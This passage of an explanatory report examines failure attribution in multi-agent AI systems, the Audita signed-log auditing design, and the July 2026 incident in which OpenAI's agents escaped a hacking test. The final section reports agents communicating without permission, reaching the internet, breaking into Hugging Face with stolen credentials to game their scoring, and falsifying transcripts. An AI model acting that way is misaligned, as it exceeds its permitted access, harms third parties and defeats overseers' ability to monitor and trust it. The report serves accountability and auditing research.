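Claude Opus 5 had the best agent scores on both short and long runs, while GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step score on short runs and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best on long runs. The 2026 test appears, from its percentages, to have included only about 28 long runs, so a single run changes a score by more than three points. Specialised methods are improving too. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that traces how an error spreads from agent to agent before choosing a step. It reports step scores 3.45 points above the previous best on long runs and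 4.40 points above it on short runs.

The highest recent scores come from models trained for the task. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 81% for identifying the agent responsible and 63% for identifying the step on another benchmark, TracerTraj. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without such training, scores 54% and 33%. But an automated process produced TracerTraj's labels, and a trained model can learn patterns in how that process assigns labels instead of learning to diagnose failures.

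Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found this on a different benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose makers created failures by injecting an error into each run. In one set of 311 runs, a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step separately found every injected error, while GPT-4.1 found 59%. Language models trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning text after the error. An expert witness could truthfully tell a court that such a tool was 99% accurate, even though it might be useless on a failure that nobody had injected.

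### Experts who disagree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark *MP-Bench* in March 2026. It keeps disagreements between experts, whereas the Who&When experts talked until they agreed. MP-Bench contains 289 runs from 121 team configurations. Of these runs, 169 are from Magentic-One, averaging 33 steps, and 120 are from CaptainAgent, averaging eight.

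Three annotators, with five to more than ten years of experience in AI, independently reviewed all the runs, which took each of them about 115 hours. For every step, they recorded whether it helped cause the failure. If it did, they explained why and described what the agent should have done. The researchers deliberately gave them no guidance on what a correct run looks like.

Of the steps that at least one annotator marked, all three annotators marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked 56.1%. The disagreement rate reached about 60% for some pairs of annotators. Some of these disagreements are about strategy. One annotator might think an agent should have searched the web before writing code, while another thinks starting with code was fine, so they blame different steps for the same wrong answer.

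MP-Bench therefore ranks the steps in each run by how many experts marked them as a cause of the failure. A model analyses each run three times, and its answers are used to produce a second ranking. A score between 0 and 1 measures how well the two rankings match, with most weight on the top places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs and 0.79 on the CaptainAgent runs, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining models from different companies worked better still.

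In and colleagues conclude from this that models only looked weak in 2025 because Who&When assumed one right answer. But MP-Bench changed the runs, labels, scoring and models all at once, so its results alone cannot show which change mattered.

### Was the benchmark to blame?

Newer models do much better on Who&When, even with only one answer per failure counted as right. On long runs, the best score for naming the right step rose from 9% with GPT-4o to 39%. Much of the weakness was therefore in the models, though some may also have come from how people questioned them. Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen 7B, a small model, named the right step in at most 14% of short runs, but a classifier trained on its internal activations found the step in 48%.

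Finding the cause of a failure also depends on how complete the record is. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote, but not the full instructions, messages and tool results it was responding to. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers cannot reliably find the cause from these logs in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs with complete records, and measured the effect of removing parts of them.

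| What is available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and a description of the system | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

The inputs also help answer the third question, what each party could have known. If an agent reports a false figure, only its inputs can show whether it misread a correct document or copied a wrong one. A company that stores only outputs cannot tell which happened.

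TraceElephant's experts also agreed fairly well before any discussion, scoring 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are not directly comparable with MP-Bench's percentages, and the tasks differed too. TraceElephant's experts looked for one step under a shared definition, while MP-Bench's annotators could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of the disagreement in MP-Bench may come from one annotator being stricter than another.

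A better test of the claim accepts every answer that works. Canale and Soulis (2026) ran such a test in *ReplayRCA*, on failures by single agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. A model reads the failed run, picks any step and supplies one replacement action. The researchers restore the shop to its state just before that step, carry out the new action and let the original agent continue. They do this five times, then take the success rate and subtract the rate they get when they repeat the agent's own action instead.

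In one failed run, nine models chose to send a better email at step 43, which raised the agent's success rate from one in five to at least four in five. Two others looked up an order at step 34, which raised it from zero to three in five. The run could have been saved at either step, so In and colleagues are right that a single label per failure can mark a good answer wrong.

But even with this scoring, the best of 13 recent models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by only 51 points on average over 62 failures. GPT-6 Astra raised it by 43, and the differences between the models were not statistically significant. For five of the failures, no model's correction ever worked. The test is demanding because a model must both find where a repair is needed and write it, and some runs may need more than one repair. Still, these misses can't be explained by a benchmark assuming that there is only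 one right answer.

Other failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied single agents that handled airline and retail customers. Only 66 of 596 failures had a step that was confirmed, by replaying the actions, to have made success impossible. In most of the others, the agent stopped when it could still have finished the task, often by handing the customer to a human. By convention, the point where the agent gave up is then labeled as the failure step. Always choosing the last step, without using any of the content, was right 67% to 96% of the time.

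### A missed tax deadline

Suppose a small company asks a team of three agents when its tax return is due. The planner must choose a web page likely to contain the answer. The searcher must report the date that applies to this company, and the checker must confirm that the reported date appears on the page.

The planner picks an accountant's blog instead of the tax authority's website. A badly laid out table on the blog gives 30 June for small companies and 30 September for large ones. The searcher misreads it and reports 30 September. The checker finds that date on the page and approves the answer. The company files late and pays a $5,000 penalty.

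Correcting any one of these steps would have prevented the failure. The tax authority's page states the date clearly, the blog also contained the right date, and the checker would have sent the answer back if it had read the row heading.

| Rule | Agent it picks out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest error | Planner | The poor choice of source came first |
| Last chance to stop it | Checker | The team could still have recovered until the checker approved the date |
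| Breach of assigned role | Searcher | Only the searcher failed to do what its instructions required |

As in Tempe, every error is a but-for cause, and so an actual cause, and all the errors have the same degree of responsibility. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a tool that reruns steps to measure their effect, uses Shapley values when steps interact, but here those values would give each agent a one-third share.

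Under Who&When's definition, the planner caused the failure. TraceElephant's definition looks for the point at which failure became inevitable, which suggests the checker. But Chen and colleagues add that a later agent is to blame for missing an earlier mistake only if it was explicitly responsible for catching it. The developer could argue that checking the row was never part of the checker's job, and the parties would then dispute the wording of a prompt.

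Some tools settle such disputes with built-in rules. The method by Liao and colleagues breaks ties with preset "responsibility-boundary" principles, which distinguish, for instance, between writing a plan and executing it. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prompts a model to prefer the earliest of several similar candidates, and also the first step where the agent had enough information to act correctly. These rules are sensible for debugging, but a court that saw only the result, "the planner, step 1", would not know that a rule about timing or duty had produced it.

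Hindsight is also a problem for the last-chance rule. Canale and Soulis also had models supervise runs as they happened, without knowing which would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45 points when it diagnosed failures afterwards, but by only 31 when it supervised the same runs live. Three other models showed no clear difference, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol. Even so, an expert who finds the checker's mistake after learning about the penalty has not shown that a reasonable checker would have noticed it at the time.

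### Can anyone rerun the failure?

The example stated that each correction would have worked, but in a real dispute someone would have to show this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that investigators cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure by reading a finished log. They want investigators to restore the system to the relevant moment, change only the suspected factor and let the agent continue. Many attribution methods, including the one by Liao and colleagues, instead use a language model to predict what would have happened.

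Restoring a system exactly is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and later restored them. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers included it, every restored run matched the original.

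A developer who checked only that the copies agreed would have confidently presented the wrong rerun. Tamper-evident records would not have exposed the problem, because nobody had altered them. The other side would need a comparison between the restored run and the original, with no correction applied to either. In the tax case, the other side would also need the blog as it looked on the day and access to the same version of each model.

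### Whom to repair, whom to hold responsible

After the late tax return, a sensible developer would probably rewrite the checker's instructions so that it reads the row heading as well as the date. This small change would also catch similar mistakes by other searchers. Yet the checker followed its instructions exactly. The best place for a repair is where a change prevents the most trouble for the least effort, even if nobody did anything wrong there.

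Responsibility, however, has to rest with a person or an organisation. That could be the developer who wrote the checker's narrow instructions, the firm that supplied the searcher, the business that sold the team as suitable for tax questions, or the company that relied on its answer. None of them appears in the log as a step, so failure attribution cannot identify them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an agent is sometimes the wrong unit to treat as the cause of a failure. It allows automated tools to propose a label, but requires a decision by a named person before an attribution assigns responsibility to an organisation.

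| Question | What failure attribution can show in the tax case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who did what? | Which agent chose, misread and approved | Who wrote the instructions and supplied each agent |
| Would the outcome have differed? | Yes, if reruns confirm that each correction works | Whether the company would have filed on time with the right date |
| What could each party have known? | What each agent had in front of it, if the log includes inputs | Whether the developer knew that the searcher misread tables |
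| What duty did each have? | What each agent's instructions required | What the seller owed the customer |
| Can an opposing party trust the record? | Only with a complete log and a rerun that matches the original | Whether the developer will hand over either |

Nobody had to answer for the failures in these benchmarks. In a real case, the most useful evidence might be attributions the developer made long before the harm, since Who&When's results suggest that patterns over many runs are more reliable than a verdict on one. If a developer had traced failures in 40 earlier runs to the searcher misreading tables, and recorded this in its debugging reports, it could hardly call the forty-first a surprise. It would also have good reason to keep those reports from the other side, as Workday did with its internal bias tests.

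## Audita: signed records joined to causal grading

Tools that find which agent caused a failure assume that nobody has altered the log they analyse. A developer debugging its own agents can usually assume this, but a customer suing that developer can't. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes securing the log before analysing causes. Du and Chen, engineers at Duke University, designed the system for factories and warehouses where an AI system commands a fleet of robots. It is probably the fullest attempt so far to combine auditing, formal verification and explainability. It gives auditors a protected record, uses a formal model to grade each party's part in the harm, and provides the evidence behind each grade.

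### From signed message to verdict

The parties in Audita can be language models, robots or human supervisors. Every message that one party sends to another contains:

- its author and its content
- references to the earlier messages it acts on
- the change its author intends, such as a robot moving to a certain spot
- a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check

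The system rejects any command that doesn't reference an earlier message. A reference works as an admission by its author that it acted because of that message, so investigators don't have to guess which message led to which.

At regular intervals, software computes a short code from all the messages in that period and from the previous period's code. Changing or deleting one message would change the code. The operator, the vendors, the insurer and the regulator each hold a copy, so the record is tamper-evident, meaning that none of them can rewrite it without the others noticing.

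After an accident, someone declares the outcome to investigate, for example that a robot came within 0.5 metres of a person. The analysis then has four steps:

1. Software follows the references back from the outcome and drops every command whose effect never reached it, such as an order that another agent cancelled in time.
2. It grades the remaining commands, and any required command that nobody sent, using Halpern's modified definition of actual cause. A party's grade is its degree of responsibility, from 0 to 1.
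3. It reruns the events without each supposed cause. If the risk of the outcome does not fall by a set margin, it does not report that cause.
4. It produces a verdict on each party under the four headings of a negligence claim: duty, breach, causation and harm.

A party is culpable only if it both breached a duty and helped cause the outcome. The grades are not shares and need not add up to 1, so nobody could use them directly to divide damages. Du and Chen intend the verdict as an input to legal judgement, not a replacement for it.

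### A halt that nobody ordered

To test Audita, Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a set of simulated accidents in a facility with several robots. In one type of accident, a planner orders a robot to drive along a corridor at a permitted speed. A sensor then reports that a person has entered. The register of duties requires a supervising agent to order a halt within a set time, but the agent does nothing, and the robot comes too close to the person.

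An ordinary log has no entry for the supervisor's failure to order a halt. Audita treats the missing halt as an event because the register required it. Without the planner's command, the robot would not have moved. To test the supervisor's part, the software adds the halt that a rule-following supervisor would have ordered after the same sensor report, and the robot stops in time. Either change alone is enough to prevent the outcome, so both parties get a grade of 1.

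| Party | Duty | Breach | Grade | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Keep to the permitted speed | No | 1 | Involved but not culpable |
| Supervisor | Order a halt when a person enters | Yes | 1 | Culpable |

The simulator measures harm as the robot's kinetic energy when it first comes too close. For a 200 kg robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, that is ½ × 200 × 1.5² = 225 joules.

Checking whether each command took effect matters most when the logs look the same. Suppose two agents each order a robot to speed up, and either order would be enough to cause an accident. Each agent gets a grade of 1/2. If a safety lock had stopped the second order from reaching the motor, the messages would be identical, but the first agent's grade would rise to 1 and the second's would fall to 0. The verdict would still record that the second agent broke the speed rule.

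This is a sensible answer to the dispute about Suzy and Billy's stones. Only Suzy caused the damage, but because breach is a separate finding, Billy's timing does not make his conduct look innocent.

### Two experiments

In the first experiment, a team of language models solved school maths problems. The team had a planner, three solvers, a verifier, and an aggregator that had to combine the solvers' answers by a declared rule. Du and Chen planted faults and generated three sets of 480 cases. In 138 of 145 failures, the aggregator was a cause alongside the solver that made the mistake, because following the declared rule would have prevented the wrong answer. Du and Chen had expected most failures to have a single cause.

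The second experiment used CulpaBench, whose accident types draw on 42 entries from public sources. These sources include safety inspectors' reports and Layne (2023), *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, which found 41 deaths, 24 of them during maintenance. Of the 42 entries, 11 involved a wrong command, 11 a missing safeguard, and seven a machine that started unexpectedly. None involved two causes that could each have caused the accident alone, so Du and Chen took that type from legal and philosophical writing.

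They measured how far each method's grades were from the correct ones, with 0 as a perfect score.

| Method | Error on maths problems | Average error on CulpaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Remove one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.159 | 0.000 |

On the maths problems, the version of Audita in the table was not given the correct answers. A version that was given them had an error of 0.170. Both versions had less than a third of the language model's error. Audita's advantage over the Shapley value was much smaller, and when a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, ran the team, the Shapley value did better, with an error of 0.041 against Audita's 0.111. The main experiment used a 2024 model, Qwen2.5-72B, both to solve the problems and to read the logs. Newer models are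 much better at finding failures, so Audita's threefold advantage over the language model may have shrunk.

CulpaBench also included 300 accidents that were nobody's fault. Audita assigned no blame in any of them, while the language model named a culprit every time, even though its prompt offered "none" as an answer. In another 74 accidents, a worker doing maintenance was hit because nobody had sent the required halt. Audita identified only the party that should have sent it as responsible. The method of removing one step at a time always identified the innocent party whose command had moved the machine.

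The correct grades come from the same definitions that Audita uses, though separate code calculated them. Audita's perfect score therefore shows that the software computes what Du and Chen intended, but not that those definitions are the right way to measure responsibility. In the factory example, equal degrees of responsibility and unequal Shapley values were both defensible, but the Shapley values would count as errors in a benchmark built this way. Duties explain most of the improvement on the maths problems, where Audita without them did no better than removing one step at a time.

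The advantage also depends on being able to rerun events. On the Who&When benchmark, which consists of stored logs, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 41% of runs. A language model did so in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how it read the log.

Calculating the grades gets slow when many commands interact. It took about one second with 8 candidate causes and about a minute with 14, roughly doubling with each extra candidate. At that rate, 24 candidates would take about 18 hours, which is acceptable for a lawsuit but too slow for routine checks of every near miss.

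All of this evidence comes from simulations. Du and Chen have not yet tried Audita on physical robots or in a working factory, and no one outside the team appears to have published a test of it. Audita also handles only harms that happen at a definite moment, so it does not cover injuries that build up over months of repetitive work.

### Framing, forgery and missing evidence

Du and Chen prove several theorems about what a dishonest party can achieve. The most important for defendants is that a party that followed its registered duties is never found culpable. They acknowledge that this follows almost directly from the definitions, because only a party's own signed messages, or its failure to send a required one, can count as a breach.

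The protection is still useful, because causation alone would not provide it. Suppose an attacker programs its agent to send a dangerous command only when it receives a certain harmless message from a competitor's agent, and to cite that message. The competitor's message is then a but-for cause of the accident, with a grade of 1. Signatures cannot prevent this, because every message is authentic. In 600 simulated attacks of this and a related kind, the victim's grade always rose to 1, but Audita never found the victim culpable. It also identified the attacker each time, by showing that the victim's message would not have been decisive if the attacker had behaved as declared.

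Another theorem covers destroyed evidence. In the example of two agents who each ordered a robot to speed up, each has a grade of 1/2. If someone deletes the second order from the record, the first agent might have been the only cause, so Audita reports a range from 1/2 to 1 and names the author of the missing message. Deleting evidence can therefore make a grade uncertain, but it cannot clear an agent outright. The range included the correct grade in all 450 tests. Forged messages failed the signature check and changed nothing, but in an unsigned copy of the log they framed an innocent party in all 450 attempts.

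An agent can follow all its rules and still make an honest mistake that causes harm. An auditor who has only the record, whether human or software, therefore cannot both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every harmful mistake. The auditor could avoid this limit only by knowing the right answer to the agent's task, which is easy for a school maths problem but much harder for a decision about how to route robots through a busy warehouse.

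### When the assumptions fail

The guarantees assume that investigators can rerun events exactly, that all influence between parties passes through the record, and that nobody steals a key.

Du and Chen achieved exact reruns with downloadable models, fixed random numbers and a server that ran one replay at a time. Many companies instead use hosted models, which run on the provider's computers. Even handling several requests together can change how a computer rounds numbers, and so what the model writes. For hosted models, Audita therefore compares how often the accident happens with and without the supposed cause. To be 95% confident, it requires the observed frequency to fall by at least

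δ + 2·√(ln(80)/(2n))

where n is the number of reruns of each version and δ is the smallest reduction in risk that counts. Even with δ close to zero, confirming a fall from 60% to 40% takes about 220 reruns of each version. Du and Chen report no experiment with hosted models, so it is unclear how well this works in practice.

Human behavior is even harder to reproduce in a rerun. Software can add the halt that a human supervisor should have ordered, but it cannot determine how a frightened worker would have reacted to it.

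People also influence each other in ways that no message system records. Du and Chen tested this in a simulation by moving 31% of the coordination between parties off the record. The audit then missed 0.157 of the responsibility, but in 1,200 trials it never assigned too much to anyone, which is reassuring for innocent parties. The simulation does not show how much influence is off the record in a real workplace, or whether the most powerful people leave the fewest messages. If a manager tells an operator in person to skip a safety check, the audit will find only the operator responsible, and its cryptographic proof will support using that operator as a moral crumple zone.

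Similarly, an agent may obey instructions that an outsider has hidden in a web page. The agent signs the harmful command with its own key, and the outsider signs nothing.

If a thief uses the planner's key, the record will show that the planner sent the message. Du and Chen did not measure the effect of stolen keys, and they leave key management to existing methods. Even when no key is stolen, a signature identifies only the key used, so if three shift managers share one login, it cannot show which of them approved a command.

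### Who writes the duties?

The verdict depends heavily on the register of duties. When Du and Chen changed only the register, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that a verdict should always come with the standard behind it, but they do not say who should write that standard.

On 18 June 2016, Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator at Ajin USA's car-parts factory in Alabama, entered an enclosure of robots to deal with a sensor fault. A machine started up, and a robotic arm struck and killed her. Employers must have and use procedures for cutting the power before anyone does such work. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, Ajin had known for at least two years that its supervisors were not enforcing these procedures effectively. In the 15 minutes before the accident, workers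 entered the enclosures without cutting the power at least five times in front of supervisors, who did nothing.

If Audita had been running in that factory and its register had required anyone entering an enclosure to cut the power, it would have found Elsea and her co-workers in breach. If the register had also required supervisors to stop anyone who had not cut the power, Audita would have found the supervisors in breach too. Under either register, Audita would have had no record of what the company knew unless somebody had put it in a recorded message.

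The law put the duty on the employer. Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful violation and had to pay the maximum fine, $500,000, plus $1 million to Elsea's estate. The U.S. Department of Labor (2016) had also cited two staffing agencies, which a model of the factory floor could easily have left out.

If the factory's operator writes the register, it can give itself few duties and the robot vendors many, and the theorem about rule-following parties will then protect the operator. Vendors would resist this in contract negotiations, and an insurer might too, but workers usually have no part in them. Du and Chen suggest that the operator, vendors and insurer could jointly sign each part of the record. Workers' representatives and a safety regulator should at least be able to review the register before anyone relies on it.

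Duties in the register must also be precise enough for software to check them against the messages a party sent and received. A speed limit is precise enough, but a duty to take reasonable care is not until somebody translates it into rules.

| Question | What Audita adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who did what? | Signed messages in order, and required messages that nobody sent | Spoken orders and other influence off the record |
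| Would the outcome have differed? | A rerun without the supposed cause | Human reactions, and certainty about hosted models |
| What could each party have known? | Which messages had reached it when it acted | What it knew from elsewhere or should have found out |
| What duty did each have? | A check against a register | Whether the register is fair and complete |
| Can an opposing party trust the record? | Anyone with the codes can detect later changes | Stolen keys, and messages deleted before the software computes the code |

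### Other work on agent identities and logs

Audita relies on every agent having its own key, which is not yet normal practice. An agent identity is a credential that shows other systems which agent is acting and, ideally, on whose behalf. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asking for advice on how to issue and revoke agents' keys, keep tamper-proof logs, and connect an agent's action to the human who authorised it. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The initial project covers agents inside a company but not external agents from untrusted sources, which are likely to cause some of the hardest disputes.

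Proposals for internet standards divide the problem differently. *Agent Accountability* (Mih, Sato and colleagues, 2026) separates whether an agent had permission to act from which human authorised the specific action, so that an outsider can verify each independently. This could help with human managers, because their approval would become part of the record, but only if they give it through the system. Interest is growing, and Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents was a recurring theme at a recent internet standards meeting in San Francisco.

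The closest alternative to Audita is *Auditable Agents*, a position paper by Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026). They argue that an auditor needs five things: what the agent did, the context, enough detail to check it against a policy, the chain of responsibility, and protection against tampering. A single missing field can make a policy impossible to check, however much else the log contains. For instance, if the log omits approvals, an auditor can't tell from it whether an email that needed approval received it.

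Nian and colleagues also report that software that checks each action before it happens and writes a signed record adds a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds. Companies can therefore hardly claim that such records would slow their agents down. The software works with 14 existing agent frameworks, so it should be easier to adopt than Audita, which requires every party to use its message format. But it reliably records only the agent that acted, not the full chain of agents and people who delegated the task. Audita's compulsory references are meant to preserve that chain.

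Most companies have neither system. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, Duraphe points out that the Model Context Protocol, the usual way to connect agents to a company's data, has no built-in standard for tracing or logging. He writes that, until an incident forces them to look, most companies assume they could find out what an agent did and who authorised it.

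## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No human had told them to do this, and OpenAI had to find out what they had done.

Most of what the public knows comes from two reports published on 26 August, OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They left an enormous amount of evidence, and OpenAI, which had run them, held nearly all of it.

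### Who attacked Hugging Face?

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent communicating with others without permission, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test; they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find an administrator-level break-in to an internal service and shut the service down |
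| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents' activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
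| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face soon had a good record of what the attackers did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that the company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own role. But the agents had used Hugging Face users' login credentials, so the account names did not show who was behind the attack.

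OpenAI connected its agents to the attack almost by accident. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. It also reported that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls the discovery about the credentials his favourite detail of the incident.

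The 19 July alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack on Hugging Face was about the agents' activity inside OpenAI, which OpenAI describes as separate from the attack. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover the attack. Agent identities of the kind NIST is considering would probably not have helped Hugging Face, because an agent that uses other people's credentials is unlikely to present its own.

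### What OpenAI could have known

About six weeks before the attack, OpenAI's staff had seen agents communicate without permission and reach the internet. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders who dealt with the 5 July break-in did not know about the agents' communication channel or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

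Uber had a similar problem with its unwatched camera footage in Tempe. A manager who never heard about the May sighting has a reasonable excuse, but the company has a weaker one because it decides how its teams share warnings.

OpenAI and California disagree about how predictable the attack was. OpenAI attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls it "entirely foreseeable". Both could be partly right. It would have been hard to predict that hundreds of agents would attack this particular company, but after 5 July it was much easier to predict that agents in these tests would break out again.

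After 5 July, OpenAI removed the credentials that the agents had shared, blocked the flaw it knew about and reported it to the software's developer. But it resumed the tests two days later, before it understood what the agents had been doing, and it is hard to say whether a careful company would have done the same. As with experimental cars in 2018, there was no settled standard for testing such agents, so a court would have to work out what reasonable care required.

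OpenAI also published evidence about what would have happened if it had run the test differently:

- No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. During the attack, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among these 198.
- OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In later experiments, adding the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100.
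- When OpenAI searched its training records afterwards, it found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating in ways similar to those they used in July.

The second result comes from rerunning models under different conditions. It does not prove that the safeguards would have prevented the attack, since a rate one hundredth as high can still produce some misbehaviour when enough agents are running. There was also a good reason to switch the safeguards off, because a company cannot know how strong they need to be unless it tests a model without them. But removing them for a test gives the company a stronger duty to make sure nothing can get out.

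The third result bears on what OpenAI could have known, because the evidence was in its records before July, though nobody had searched for it with these incidents in mind.

### An audit on the company's terms

Two METR staff members and the Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits in July and August. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

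OpenAI also set the period the audit covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May sighting and the agents' later activity inside OpenAI. The agreement ruled out examining how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI had investigated. The staff's decisions of 27 June and 5 July fell within the period, but none of the seven questions was about them. The audit therefore examined the agents' records but not the company's conduct.

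The main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and 65,000 hours for all of them, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that they often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and it could not rule out that its own analysis agents had lied. It also said that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time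 available without AI help.

The other model, an internal research model, accounted for about 95% of the attackers. The investigators could not run it because OpenAI had cut off access after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. That is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevented the most useful test, which would have been to put the model back in the same situation and change one thing at a time.

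OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. One of the noted removals concerned how the internal model was trained and used, which someone looking for the cause would want to know.

At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out the limits of this set, and OpenAI later provided a much broader one. To check how complete it was, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. An auditor who depends on a client for data should always do a similar check, but New York's hiring law does not require one. The agents had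 falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though METR found only small-scale tests of this.

The audit did establish roughly how many agents joined in, who coordinated them and in what order things happened. OpenAI's summary gives the usual account of their motive, which is that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that the attackers mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored. Many already had the right answers but believed that the scoring software would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

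The evidence for these motives comes largely from chains of thought, which do not always reflect a model's actual reasoning. Still, some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task, and then joined in. A person who wrote such a note would struggle to deny knowing this. An AI system cannot bear blame, so the note is more useful as evidence about how the system was trained.

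### Was the audit independent?

Critics objected to nearly all of these terms. They said the team was too small, and asked why it could examine only one period when agents had also taken over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. They thought it unwise to analyse the attack with a model that had taken part in it. Some argued that the report should not be called independent, since OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the same people next time. One proposed giving investigators the access that the NTSB has after a crash, with a law to compel companies that would not grant it voluntarily.

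METR acknowledges this conflict. It says that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. These concerns influenced its judgement calls in drafting and editing. But it stands by its conclusions on the seven questions, and it credits OpenAI with answering frankly and twice inviting the team back to see more data.

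The defence is convincing on the findings. The report includes several unflattering findings about OpenAI's models and describes its own weaknesses in more detail than most critics did. The objection about scope is harder to answer, because an investigator can answer seven questions honestly and still leave out the most damaging one. Here, the missing question was why people at OpenAI let the tests continue.

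Before this inquiry began, METR had asked for much more from AI companies in general. It proposed that they keep systematic records of such incidents and allow root-cause investigations of the worst ones, led or at least reviewed by independent researchers. The investigators would try to find out what drove the misbehaviour, how training produced it, and whether the company's planned remedies would address the cause. The Decoder lists the access they would need.

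| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed questions |
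| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data | Outside the agreed questions |

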